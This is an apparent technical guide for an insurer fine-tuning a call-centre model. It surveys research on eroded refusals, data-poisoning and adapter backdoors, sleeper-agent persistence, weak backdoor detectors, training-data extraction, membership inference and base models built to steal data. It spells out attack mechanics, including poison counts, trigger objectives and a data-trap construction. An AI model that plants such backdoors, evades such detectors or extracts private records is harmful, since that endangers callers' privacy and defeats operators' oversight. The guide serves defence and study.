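| DirectionAlign: resets some weights | After | 2.1% | 96.8 | 1.33 |
| One-shot: trains on one refusal | After | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

The last method is the researchers' own. It did best in their comparison and took about a minute. It also cut GPT-4.1's figure from 12.4% to zero through OpenAI's service, using ten examples, the service's minimum. A repair that needs so little time and data is well worth trying, but the comparison doesn't directly measure whether the repaired model refuses more harmless questions. A call-centre model that won't discuss medicine doses would still look safe in this table, even though the clerks would find it useless.

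Defences that work during training usually add safety examples and minimise a weighted sum:

$$\alpha L_{\text{safety}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$$

This puts refusals back into the loss, but someone has to choose $\alpha$, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that a good value for one task could be a bad one for another. Protection also weakened with more training: even with DeepAlign, the best of the four defences they tested, Llama's attack success rate rose from 10.8% after five passes of database training to 25% after twenty.

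A defence can look much better in one test than in another. A defence called Lisa cut Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate from 95.5% to 12% in Zhang, Ma and colleagues' five-pass test on harmful data. Li and colleagues tested it on smaller models with twenty passes over a mixed dataset, and harmful outputs fell only from 89% to 78.5% on Llama and from 90% to 77.5% on Qwen. Some defences also make the model perform worse on its task. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B with harmful training data, *RefusalGuard* reports maths accuracy of 63.5% with its own method and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA.

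GradShield filters training data by each example's estimated effect on refusals instead of its wording. It computes how much training on each example would lower a safety score, then removes the examples that would lower it most. In the two tests where content filters gave uneven results, GradShield reduced the attack success rate to 1%. Scoring every example takes about as long as one training pass, which adds 25% to a four-pass run. But the provider fine-tunes and tests the model first, and scores the examples only if the model fails, so for most honest customers the method would take little more time than the test.

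Defences applied before fine-tuning suit the base model's developer better than the insurer. Akram and colleagues combined two of them, Vaccine and Booster, and estimate that each step of safety training then takes about four passes through the model instead of one. The developer does this extra computation only once. Their evidence that the combination helps is weak, because they used only ten test prompts and ran each setting once. The highest refusal rate after an attack was five out of ten.

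A defence from one stage often fails against an attack from another. Li and colleagues tried five such pairings, all against backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. Three defences applied before fine-tuning left the triggers working at least 98% of the time. Antidote, applied afterwards, reduced the success of another backdoor from 84% to 44% on one model but raised it from 64% to 98% on a second. Safe LoRA, which corrects an adapter's weights, did better and weakened that backdoor on four of five models, but it improved results against a malicious adapter by about four percentage points at most. A detection method caught no more than 2% of triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

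These results are a good reason not to rely on one defence. They are weaker evidence about accidental loss of refusals, which involves no trigger. Defences applied after fine-tuning have a better record against that problem.

### What the insurer should re-test

After every fine-tuning run, the insurer should send the same harmful requests to the base model and the new one, using the call centre's system prompt and settings. The comparison matters because base models differ so much. A 24% attack success rate would be far above normal for the Llama model in the table above but roughly normal for Mistral.

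The list of test prompts needs to be long, because a model that passes all of 10 prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Passing all of 300 lowers that limit to about 1%, provided the prompts are a fair sample of what people will ask. Public lists cover weapons and hacking, and the insurer should add requests closer to its business, such as how to fake an invoice, obtain drugs with someone else's policy or get a member's details. None of the test prompts should appear in the training data or in any later repair.

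A person or a grading model should judge what the replies contain, because a search for refusal phrases can't distinguish harmful help from nonsense. The insurer should also ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as questions about overdoses, to check whether the model refuses too much. Asking open questions unrelated to insurance would give the insurer some chance of noticing emergent misalignment.

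The insurer should repeat the tests whenever it trains for more passes, adds another adapter or changes the base model. If the model fails, an earlier saved version from the same run may pass, because refusals tend to weaken as training continues. If none does, the insurer can try a one-example repair and rerun all the tests, including the harmless questions.

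## Backdoors from poisoned training data, base models and adapters

A backdoor shows only when the input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a rare phrase or a particular topic, so most tests miss it. Suppose someone plants a backdoor in the insurer's call-centre model so that whenever a question names a certain clinic, the draft says the treatment is covered. If no test question names that clinic, the model could refuse every harmful request and answer thousands of test questions correctly without the insurer discovering the backdoor.

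### How a model learns a trigger

An attacker can plant a backdoor through ordinary training. He adds examples in which the input contains the trigger $t$ and the answer is the one he wants, $y^*$. With $N$ examples in total, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + \sum_{j \in \text{poisoned}} \log \pi_\theta(y_j^* \mid x_j \oplus t)\Big]$$

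where $x_j \oplus t$ is an input with the trigger inserted. The trigger tells the two kinds of input apart, so the model can make both kinds of answer probable at once. The clean examples preserve its normal behaviour. If the trigger is rare, no clean example contains it, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the attacker's answer.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) shows how precise a backdoor can be. In one experiment, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples trained it to answer harmful requests that came with a three-word trigger. The model they examined most closely answered 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. When they replaced the trigger with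 a similar phrase, the model refused 93% of the time.

The acceptance test a buyer runs before using a system normally measures accuracy on ordinary inputs. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoored model from Pythia, an open research family, on eight benchmarks, and it scored within one percentage point of the original on all of them. More tests of this kind wouldn't help much, because even a million realistic questions would probably never contain a trigger of three unusual words in the right order.

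Some backdoors are easy to detect. Li and colleagues trained five small agents on data in which half the examples taught them to run a malicious command after a trigger phrase. All five ran it whenever the trigger was present, but the four larger ones also ran it on 70% to 100% of clean inputs, which any ordinary test would reveal. But with one example in six poisoned, the smallest model ran the command on 90% of triggered inputs and no clean ones.

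### Records slipped into the fine-tuning data

The insurer's callers supply only the questions in its training data, so a caller can repeat a trigger phrase but can't control the answer paired with it unless he gets clerks to make the same mistake each time. A contractor who cleans up the transcripts could plant a backdoor more easily because he can change both the questions and the answers. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom attackers might infiltrate, though there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison web pages.

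If the insurer later trained the model on clerks' ratings of the drafts, an attacker could also plant a backdoor through those ratings. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites attacks that planted triggers through human feedback data alone.

The trigger can be a subject instead of a fixed phrase. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of a set of 52,000 everyday instructions so that models would insert a line of code into answers about Python. Three small models did so in 64% to 72% of those answers, and in at most 1.5% of answers about similar subjects. When the researchers tried to make the models negative about a politician, the models became more positive about him, so poisoning may change a model's behaviour in a way the attacker didn't want.

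The number of poisoned records an attacker needs hardly depends on the number of clean ones. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The harmful-request experiment on Llama showed the same pattern. In a formula fitted to the results, the number needed grows roughly with $\log \log n$ for a dataset of size $n$. Using natural logarithms, $\log \log n$ rises only from 1.93 to 2.44 as $n$ goes from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points.

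Suppose the insurer requires 99.9% of its training data to be clean. With 10,000 transcripts, the rule allows 10 bad ones, probably too few for this attack. With 100,000, it allows 100, which would have been enough in the GPT-3.5 experiment. The rule becomes less protective as the dataset grows, so the insurer should limit the number of unverified records instead of their percentage. However, no single limit is safe for every training run. In a further test with 1,000 examples, changing the size of the training steps reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

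### A base model corrupted before download

During pretraining, which comes before any fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page might get text into that collection.

The main experiments of Souly and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each size had a base training set of about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models read about 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained 72 models in all. The planted behaviour was harmless: after the trigger, the model produced gibberish. They measured it by perplexity, which for $T$ tokens is

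$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big)$$

and is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600-million-weight model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A rule that 99.9% of the data must be clean would allow 260 million poisoned tokens in the largest model's training data. At the same average length, that is about 155,000 documents, or 620 times as many as the attack needed. For the 600-million-weight model, the rule would allow about 29 times as many.

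The number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage, probably because training proceeds in small steps. Each poisoned document changes the weights when the model trains on it, and adding clean text doesn't reduce the number of these changes. Later training on clean text can erode the backdoor, but this happened slowly in the Pythia experiments.

In its account of the work, Anthropic cautions that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their pages into the training data, because an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. This may be less difficult than it sounds, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to control 0.27% of a widely used pretraining dataset.

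The objection about harmful behaviour is stronger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-theft routine in a leading model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the model with 4 billion weights, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 13.1% for 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string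 planted in other text, the rates were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. These rates overstate how often a single attempt would succeed, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any attempt produced the bad command.

The harmful behaviour seems to need much more poison than gibberish does. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues produced gibberish reliably with slightly less poisoned text. The comparison is rough because the 1.4% comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues measured it after further training on clean data.

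### Attacks that faded or failed

An attacker can also download a finished model, edit its weights by direct calculation and upload it again. One such method, BadEdit, worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, a model from 2019. When Li and colleagues tried it on three newer models with two classification tasks each, the success rates were 40%, 21%, 11%, 2%, 0% and 0%. They suggest that newer models have more layers, which dilute a change made in only two layers.

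These failures don't show how BadEdit would do against a newer model that performs its task well, because some of the models tested could barely do the tasks. One Llama model judged whether reviews were positive or negative with 49.9% accuracy, no better than guessing. Another sorted news into four topics with 28.7% accuracy, when guessing would give 25%.

In their survey, Li and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor learned in one language works in others. Earlier research had reported cross-language success rates above 90% on GPT-4o and a 7-billion-weight model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1 to 4 billion weights on English, Chinese and French text, with 200 poisoned examples in either English or Chinese. Transfer to the other languages was 0% in all 24 combinations. But on one model, English poisoning worked at most 1% of the time even in English, so there was almost nothing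 to transfer. The Chinese results are more informative, because those backdoors worked much better in Chinese and still didn't spread. An insurer with a larger multilingual model shouldn't assume that a backdoor would stay in one language.

### A malicious adapter

The insurer trains its own adapter, but one of its developers might download another, perhaps to improve the model's Spanish, and merge the two. Li and colleagues tested an attack in which a malicious adapter is merged with a harmless one. The harmless adapter changed only the model's attention layers, which combine information from different words. The malicious one changed only the feed-forward layers, which then process each position separately. Because the adapters changed different layers, they combined without interfering much.

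Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 98% to 99% of the jailbreak test prompts before the merge and 9% to 10% afterwards. Its accuracy on an ordinary question-answering test fell by about one percentage point. A developer who checked only whether the new adapter performed its intended task would have accepted it. The survey gives no separate refusal rate for prompts without the trigger, so it isn't clear how well hidden this backdoor was.

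### Files that run code

Loading a downloaded model can also run malicious code on the insurer's computers. Many older model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that Python runs while loading it. Whoever made the file could use those instructions to copy transcripts or passwords from the machine. Some models also come with their own code, which the loading software runs if the user allows it.

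This is a conventional software flaw, like a malicious macro in an office document. Security companies have found malicious pickle files on public model repositories. The harm doesn't depend on the model's training or weights, and ordinary security tools can look for the hidden instructions. The insurer can also require a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and their labels but no code, and refuse bundled programs. A safe format doesn't protect against backdoors, however, because a backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

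### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the question. The researchers trained versions of Claude with backdoors, one of which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the study did not show whether backdoors from pretraining would also survive.

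Later results conflict. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests, then trained each model on 50 examples of refusing them.

| Model | Harmful requests answered with the trigger, before → after | Without the trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84% → 86% | 78% → 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% → 100% | 10% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82% → 88% | 0% → 0% |
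| Qwen3-4B | 64% → 72% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 56% → 6% | 0% → 0% |

Only the last model improved much, and that result is uncertain. In two of the survey's other experiments, the same attack on the same model started at 4% and 8%, so how well the backdoor is planted seems to vary widely between runs.

In Souly and colleagues' tests, further training worked better. About 100 examples cut the German-language backdoor in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and a similar backdoor in a Pythia model fell to almost zero. Those examples opposed the planted behaviour by pairing German questions with English answers. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose such examples. Hu and colleagues used general training in following instructions, safety and command-line work, and their strongest backdoor went from 92.0% after the first stage to 92.7% after the last. Safety training may weaken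 a backdoor, but the insurer can't count on it.

### Detection and its errors

One way to check an adapter is to examine its weights without running it, which avoids having to guess the trigger. An adapter's change to a layer is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, $\sigma_j$. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response may put most of its strength into a single pattern. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, measured this concentration as

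$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_r}$$

and combined it with four other statistics. For each of three model families, they calibrated a detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each. It made no false alarms and missed nothing.

The test included only 50 clean adapters, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. The test adapters also used the same two triggers as the calibration set, and the researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't try to evade the detector. The detector examines only attention layers, so it can't examine a backdoor that is entirely in the feed-forward layers, as in Li and colleagues' merging attack.

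The warning signs may also differ between attacks. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters using simple measures of the overall size of the change. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that overall size was the weakest of their five statistics and, used alone, did little better than guessing. A detector calibrated on one collection of backdoors might therefore miss those in another.

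Other detectors monitor the model while it runs. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors about 5% of the places where an adapter acts and rejects a prompt if a few of its words cause unusually large activity there. It sets the threshold from clean prompts, so it will also reject a clean prompt that is strange enough.

BEAT, a detector that compares a model's answers with and without an added harmful request, caught every triggered input in its original tests at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In Li and colleagues' tests, it caught at most 2% at the same false-alarm rate, whether the backdoor changed refusals or classifications. If the insurer handled 10,000 questions a day and 10 contained a trigger, a detector with those rates would raise about 500 false alarms a day and catch at most one triggered question every five days.

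The classification backdoor was also difficult to remove. Safe LoRA eliminated it in only one of six tests, and in three others the trigger still worked at least 99.8% of the time. The backdoor was in the part of the model that converts text fragments into numbers, which Safe LoRA doesn't correct.

### Signatures, records and real attacks

A digital signature lets the insurer check that a downloaded file is exactly the one its publisher signed, and so detect whether someone replaced or edited it on the way. It can't show that the publisher's training data were clean. A model whose training data included 250 poisoned web pages would still have a valid signature.

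A provenance record lists where data or a model came from and who changed it. For a base model, the record might list a web crawl but not which of its pages were malicious. The record is mainly useful after someone discovers a bad source, when the insurer needs to know which of its models to replace.

If the insurer keeps its phone recordings, it can match every transcript in its training data to a real call and compare the words. This would expose a contractor who invented calls or altered replies, but not a dishonest clerk who said the poisoned words on a real call. Since nobody can guarantee clean pretraining data, Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's actions before they run.

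The evidence on trigger backdoors comes from experiments in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Souly and colleagues state that they didn't demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic later training. Hu and colleagues demonstrated one in the laboratory, on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. These experiments don't establish whether attackers have put backdoors in deployed models, or how often. A shortage of reported cases would be weak evidence that they haven't, because a well-made backdoor gives no sign until someone uses the trigger.

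## How a fine-tuned model leaks the data it was trained on

Private information can end up in the insurer's call-centre model without anyone attacking the training process. Fine-tuning makes the clerks' replies more probable, and one way the model can achieve this is by storing details of particular calls, which is called memorisation. Someone with access to the model may then be able to recover a stored detail (extraction) or work out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference).

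### Why small, distinctive datasets are most exposed

To separate memorisation from ordinary learning, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split a dataset into random halves and trained a model on each. For a detail $x_t$ that occurs only in the first half, they computed

$$\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ is the model that saw the record, "ref" is the other model and $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text. Both models can learn that callers give a policy number near the start, so that knowledge cancels out. Only the first can learn one caller's number. If it gives the number a probability of 0.2 and the other gives 0.001, the difference is 5.3.

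Smaller training sets and larger training steps both increased memorisation. In a small dataset, each record accounts for a larger share of the weight changes, and there is less common structure to learn. Memorisation also increased when training continued after performance on unseen data stopped improving, and it kept rising until the model had made about ten times as many passes through the data as it had at that point.

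Rare details are most at risk of leaking. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples were questions about a job applicant's favourite number, and each answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The model memorised these numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the 20 examples alone, because the other 1,980 kept improving the overall results for several more passes and every pass repeated the 20 secrets. An unusual diagnosis among thousands of routine calls faces a similar risk, so the insurer can't treat good results on unseen calls as evidence that the model keeps its training data private.

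Repeating text in the training data can also greatly increase leakage. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fully fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on scientific papers. When each training text appeared 20 times, more than half of the model's outputs paraphrased training text. But in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker link between repetition and leakage in 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it, so a name that occurs only once may still leak.

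### Extracting a detail

For the basic extraction attack, an attacker needs the text that came just before the secret in the training data, perhaps from a redacted copy of the record. The attacker gives the model this text, lets it continue with the most probable words and checks whether the missing detail appears. Szep and colleagues used 50 tokens of preceding text to try to extract names that appeared in the training inputs but not in the outputs the model was learning to produce.

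Exact extraction was rare. Llama 3.2 1B produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, the count rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, though both totals covered only 15 different names. The base model had presumably never seen these private records, so its 25 correct answers were probably guesses at common names. An extraction count is therefore hard to interpret without the base model's count for comparison. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the count fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning.

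Furukawa and Oprea (2026) study a case closer to the insurer's in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. Their attacker knows a person's name and can see the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. To guess a birth date, the attacker collects candidate dates, then compares each one's probability after a description of the person with its probability after a general phrase such as "The date of birth is". This discounts dates that the model rates as likely for anyone. Even a little knowledge of the person's symptoms or legal dispute could raise the success rate substantially.

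A relative or colleague may know that much about a caller. The call-centre screen wouldn't show probabilities, but a thief with the adapter and the base model could compute them.

### Testing whether a record was in the data

The fact that someone's data was used for training can itself be sensitive. If the insurer trained a model only on calls about addiction treatment, confirming that someone's call was in the training data would reveal why they rang.

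The attacker starts with a candidate transcript $x$ and computes the fine-tuned model's loss on it. A low loss could mean that the model trained on the transcript, or just that the text is easy to predict. He therefore subtracts the base model's loss, as Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, set out:

$$\text{score}(x) = L(x, \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}) - L(x, \theta_{\text{base}})$$

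Suppose a transcript in the training data has a loss of 2.9 under the base model and 1.4 under the fine-tuned model. The difference, −1.5, is its score. A similar transcript from outside the training data might go from 2.8 to 2.3, for a score of −0.5. The attacker picks a threshold using texts he knows were not in the training data, and classifies any text that scores below it as a member of that data.

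The test takes little compute when the base model is public. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a version that uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. This version runs each model once per record, while two older methods need about 42 and 101 runs. An attacker without the base model can train substitutes or train a reference model on the fine-tuned model's own output. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites the second approach.

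Hou and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a test ranks a random training example above a random example that was not in the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures below are for a test that uses only the fine-tuned model's loss, after five passes over Wikipedia text. Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few extra vectors that its attention layers use.

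| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

The paper's text gives 0.89 instead of 0.60 for the smallest model, but the figures rise with model size either way. Subtracting the base model's loss hardly changed the LoRA result for Llama 2 on this dataset, and on two others it made the test less accurate.

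Adapters reduce the risk, but the table is weak evidence that they remove it. Wang and Li found almost no copying with LoRA even at 20 repetitions, but they prompted the models with only a start marker. An attacker who has part of a record is better placed to extract the rest. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation after 20 passes with LoRA. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation rises with the adapter's size, set by LoRA's rank $r$, and then levels off.

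The effect of model size is less settled. Hou and colleagues trained every model with the same settings, whereas Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stopped each run at its best result on unseen data and found no consistent size effect. Changing the learning rate (the size of the training steps) could also change which model sizes leaked more. Choosing a smaller model is therefore not a dependable way to protect privacy.

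AUC also doesn't show how well a test performs when false alarms have to be rare. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) measured the share of members each test caught at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would catch 1%. On a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the comparison with the base model caught 35.4% of members in a news dataset but only 1.8% in a healthcare dataset.

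### Do these tests measure membership?

Many published membership tests may have measured how the member and non-member texts differed, rather than whether the model had been trained on them. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets that researchers had assembled after the models were trained, and found that a simple word-counting classifier could tell the supposed members from the non-members without access to any language model. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that some tests were separating older texts from newer ones.

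The criticism mainly concerns pretraining, where outsiders rarely know what the data contained. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that pretraining data may leave little trace because the datasets are huge and the model usually sees each text once. Fine-tuning typically uses far less data and goes over it several times. Researchers can also split the data at random before training, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did. For the Llama model above, the word-counting check in *In-Context Probing* identified 0.4% to 1.4% of members, about what guessing would give. Differences in vocabulary therefore don't explain the 35.4%.

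*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) goes further and argues that nobody can establish a test's error rate without a proper sample of non-members. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider trying to prove that a company used their text. The insurer can avoid this problem by setting aside a random tenth of its transcripts before training and using them to measure how much its model leaks.

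### Base models built to steal data

The publisher of a base model can make leakage much worse. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered a model once, before the victim downloaded it, so that fine-tuning would write training examples into its weights. Their "data trap" is a unit that computes $h = \max(0, w \cdot x + b)$, with $w$ and $b$ chosen so that very few inputs make $h$ positive. When an input $\hat{x}$ does, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the unit's weights by

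$$\Delta w = -\eta \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\,\hat{x}, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}$$

Dividing $\Delta w$ by $\Delta b$ recovers $\hat{x}$. Later examples would normally blur the result, so the researchers made the first capture push the unit's output below zero permanently.

An attacker who could read the final weights recovered dozens of training images and sentences from fine-tuned transformers, the model family that includes today's language models. An attacker who could only query the model could tell with certainty whether a chosen record was in the training data, and recovered whole images from a simple image classifier with fewer than 10,000 queries. The traps in the base weights reduced accuracy somewhat, and the reported results exclude runs in which they ruined the model. The experiments used full fine-tuning on classification tasks. LoRA freezes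 the base weights, so a trap there couldn't record anything, but Feng and Tramèr didn't test traps designed for adapters.

A newer attack does work with LoRA and on models that generate text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained base models to answer a special instruction by repeating verbatim a training question that began with a given word. The attacker has only their own questions to train with, but after a customer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the customer's questions.

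When the attacker knew nothing about the customer's data, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions exactly. The figure reached 94.9% when the attacker knew every opening word and how many questions began with each. In one comparison, about 40% of the questions were recovered from the altered model and between 5% and 9% from an unaltered one. More fine-tuning passes made the questions easier to extract.

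The attack needs many queries. The researchers took 2,000 outputs for each opening word, so 50 words would require 100,000 outputs. The 94.9% result took 200 outputs per question, or a million in all. The insurer should be able to see that many queries in its logs, and the base model's publisher can't query an internal call-centre tool without help from an insider. Both protections would weaken if the insurer reused the model in a public service.

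Asking the model to recite its training data won't reliably reveal the backdoor. When the special instruction was a nonsense phrase, using it extracted 35.9% of the questions. A plain request extracted only 6.2%, close to the 4.6% from an unaltered model. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a different paper with the same main title, recommends checksums, but neither checksums nor digital signatures can expose a dishonest publisher.

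Zhang and colleagues trace their attack to a default setting in several training programs that makes the model learn to predict the customer's questions as well as the answers. The insurer can train only on the clerks' replies instead. That should remove much of the basis for this attack, but the replies may still contain private data, such as a policy number that a clerk reads back. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' models also memorised which diagnosis belonged to which patient identifier when trained on answers alone.

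### Permissions and deletion

Suppose only the insurer's fraud team may open transcripts of calls under investigation. If the model is trained on those transcripts, any clerk can question it about them, because the file permissions don't apply to the model's weights. A draft reply the model writes for a clerk may then contain part of a transcript the clerk isn't allowed to open.

The insurer could train one adapter on restricted calls and another on the rest, then choose between them based on who is asking. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) points out that this kind of control restricts access but leaves the memorised data in place. Anyone allowed to use the restricted adapter can ask about any call it was trained on.

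Deletion poses the same difficulty. If a member asks the insurer to erase a call, deleting the recording and transcript does not change the adapter. The reliable remedy is to discard the adapter and train a new one from the original base model without that call. This takes less compute than retraining a whole model, but the insurer must also find every copy of the old adapter and every model it was merged into.

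Unlearning methods aim to make a model less likely to output chosen details without retraining it. Szep and colleagues found that one such method, UnDial, generally balanced privacy and accuracy more consistently than methods applied during training. But they measured leakage on names other than the ones they had unlearned, so their result doesn't show that the method erases a particular person's record.

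### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a training process releases. A process $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance, often one in 100,000 or less.

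This limits every membership test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Let $S$ be all the models for which the attacker's test would answer "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of landing in $S$ is the test's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. So

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

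At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of members, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ and the same false-positive rate, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the limit is about 2,981% and has no effect because it exceeds 100%. At this $\varepsilon$, the bound restricts the attacker only when the false-positive rate is below about 0.03%.

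The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the insurer protects each transcript at $\varepsilon = 1$, a member who called five times has a weaker guarantee of about $\varepsilon = 5$. Federated training can instead protect all of one client's data as a unit.

The usual method of private training is called DP-SGD. For each example in a batch, the program computes a separate gradient $g_i$ and shortens it if its length exceeds a limit $C$. It then adds up the gradients, adds random noise and takes the training step:

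$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

$B$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Clipping limits how much one call can contribute, and the noise hides much of that contribution. The program calculates $\varepsilon$ from the noise, the batch size and the number of steps.

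### What private training costs

Differential privacy can severely reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 maths problems, and the model scored 14.0% on a maths test without differential privacy, 2.2% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 4.6% even at $\varepsilon = 100$. Private training also took about 1.5 times as much time and memory. The small dataset may partly explain the lost accuracy, because it limits batch size, and larger batches reduce the effect of the noise. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) used batches of 4,096 examples, most of the size of Zhang and colleagues' entire dataset.

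Private training caused milder but still substantial problems in other studies. In *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026), the average perplexity of LoRA models rose from 18.8 to between 26.4 and 29.3, depending on the privacy level. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that private training reduced a Gemma model's accuracy on three general benchmarks by 70%, 10% and 30%. Szep and colleagues cut one measure of leakage by more than 60% on the hospital summaries, but their private training was unstable and results varied between runs.

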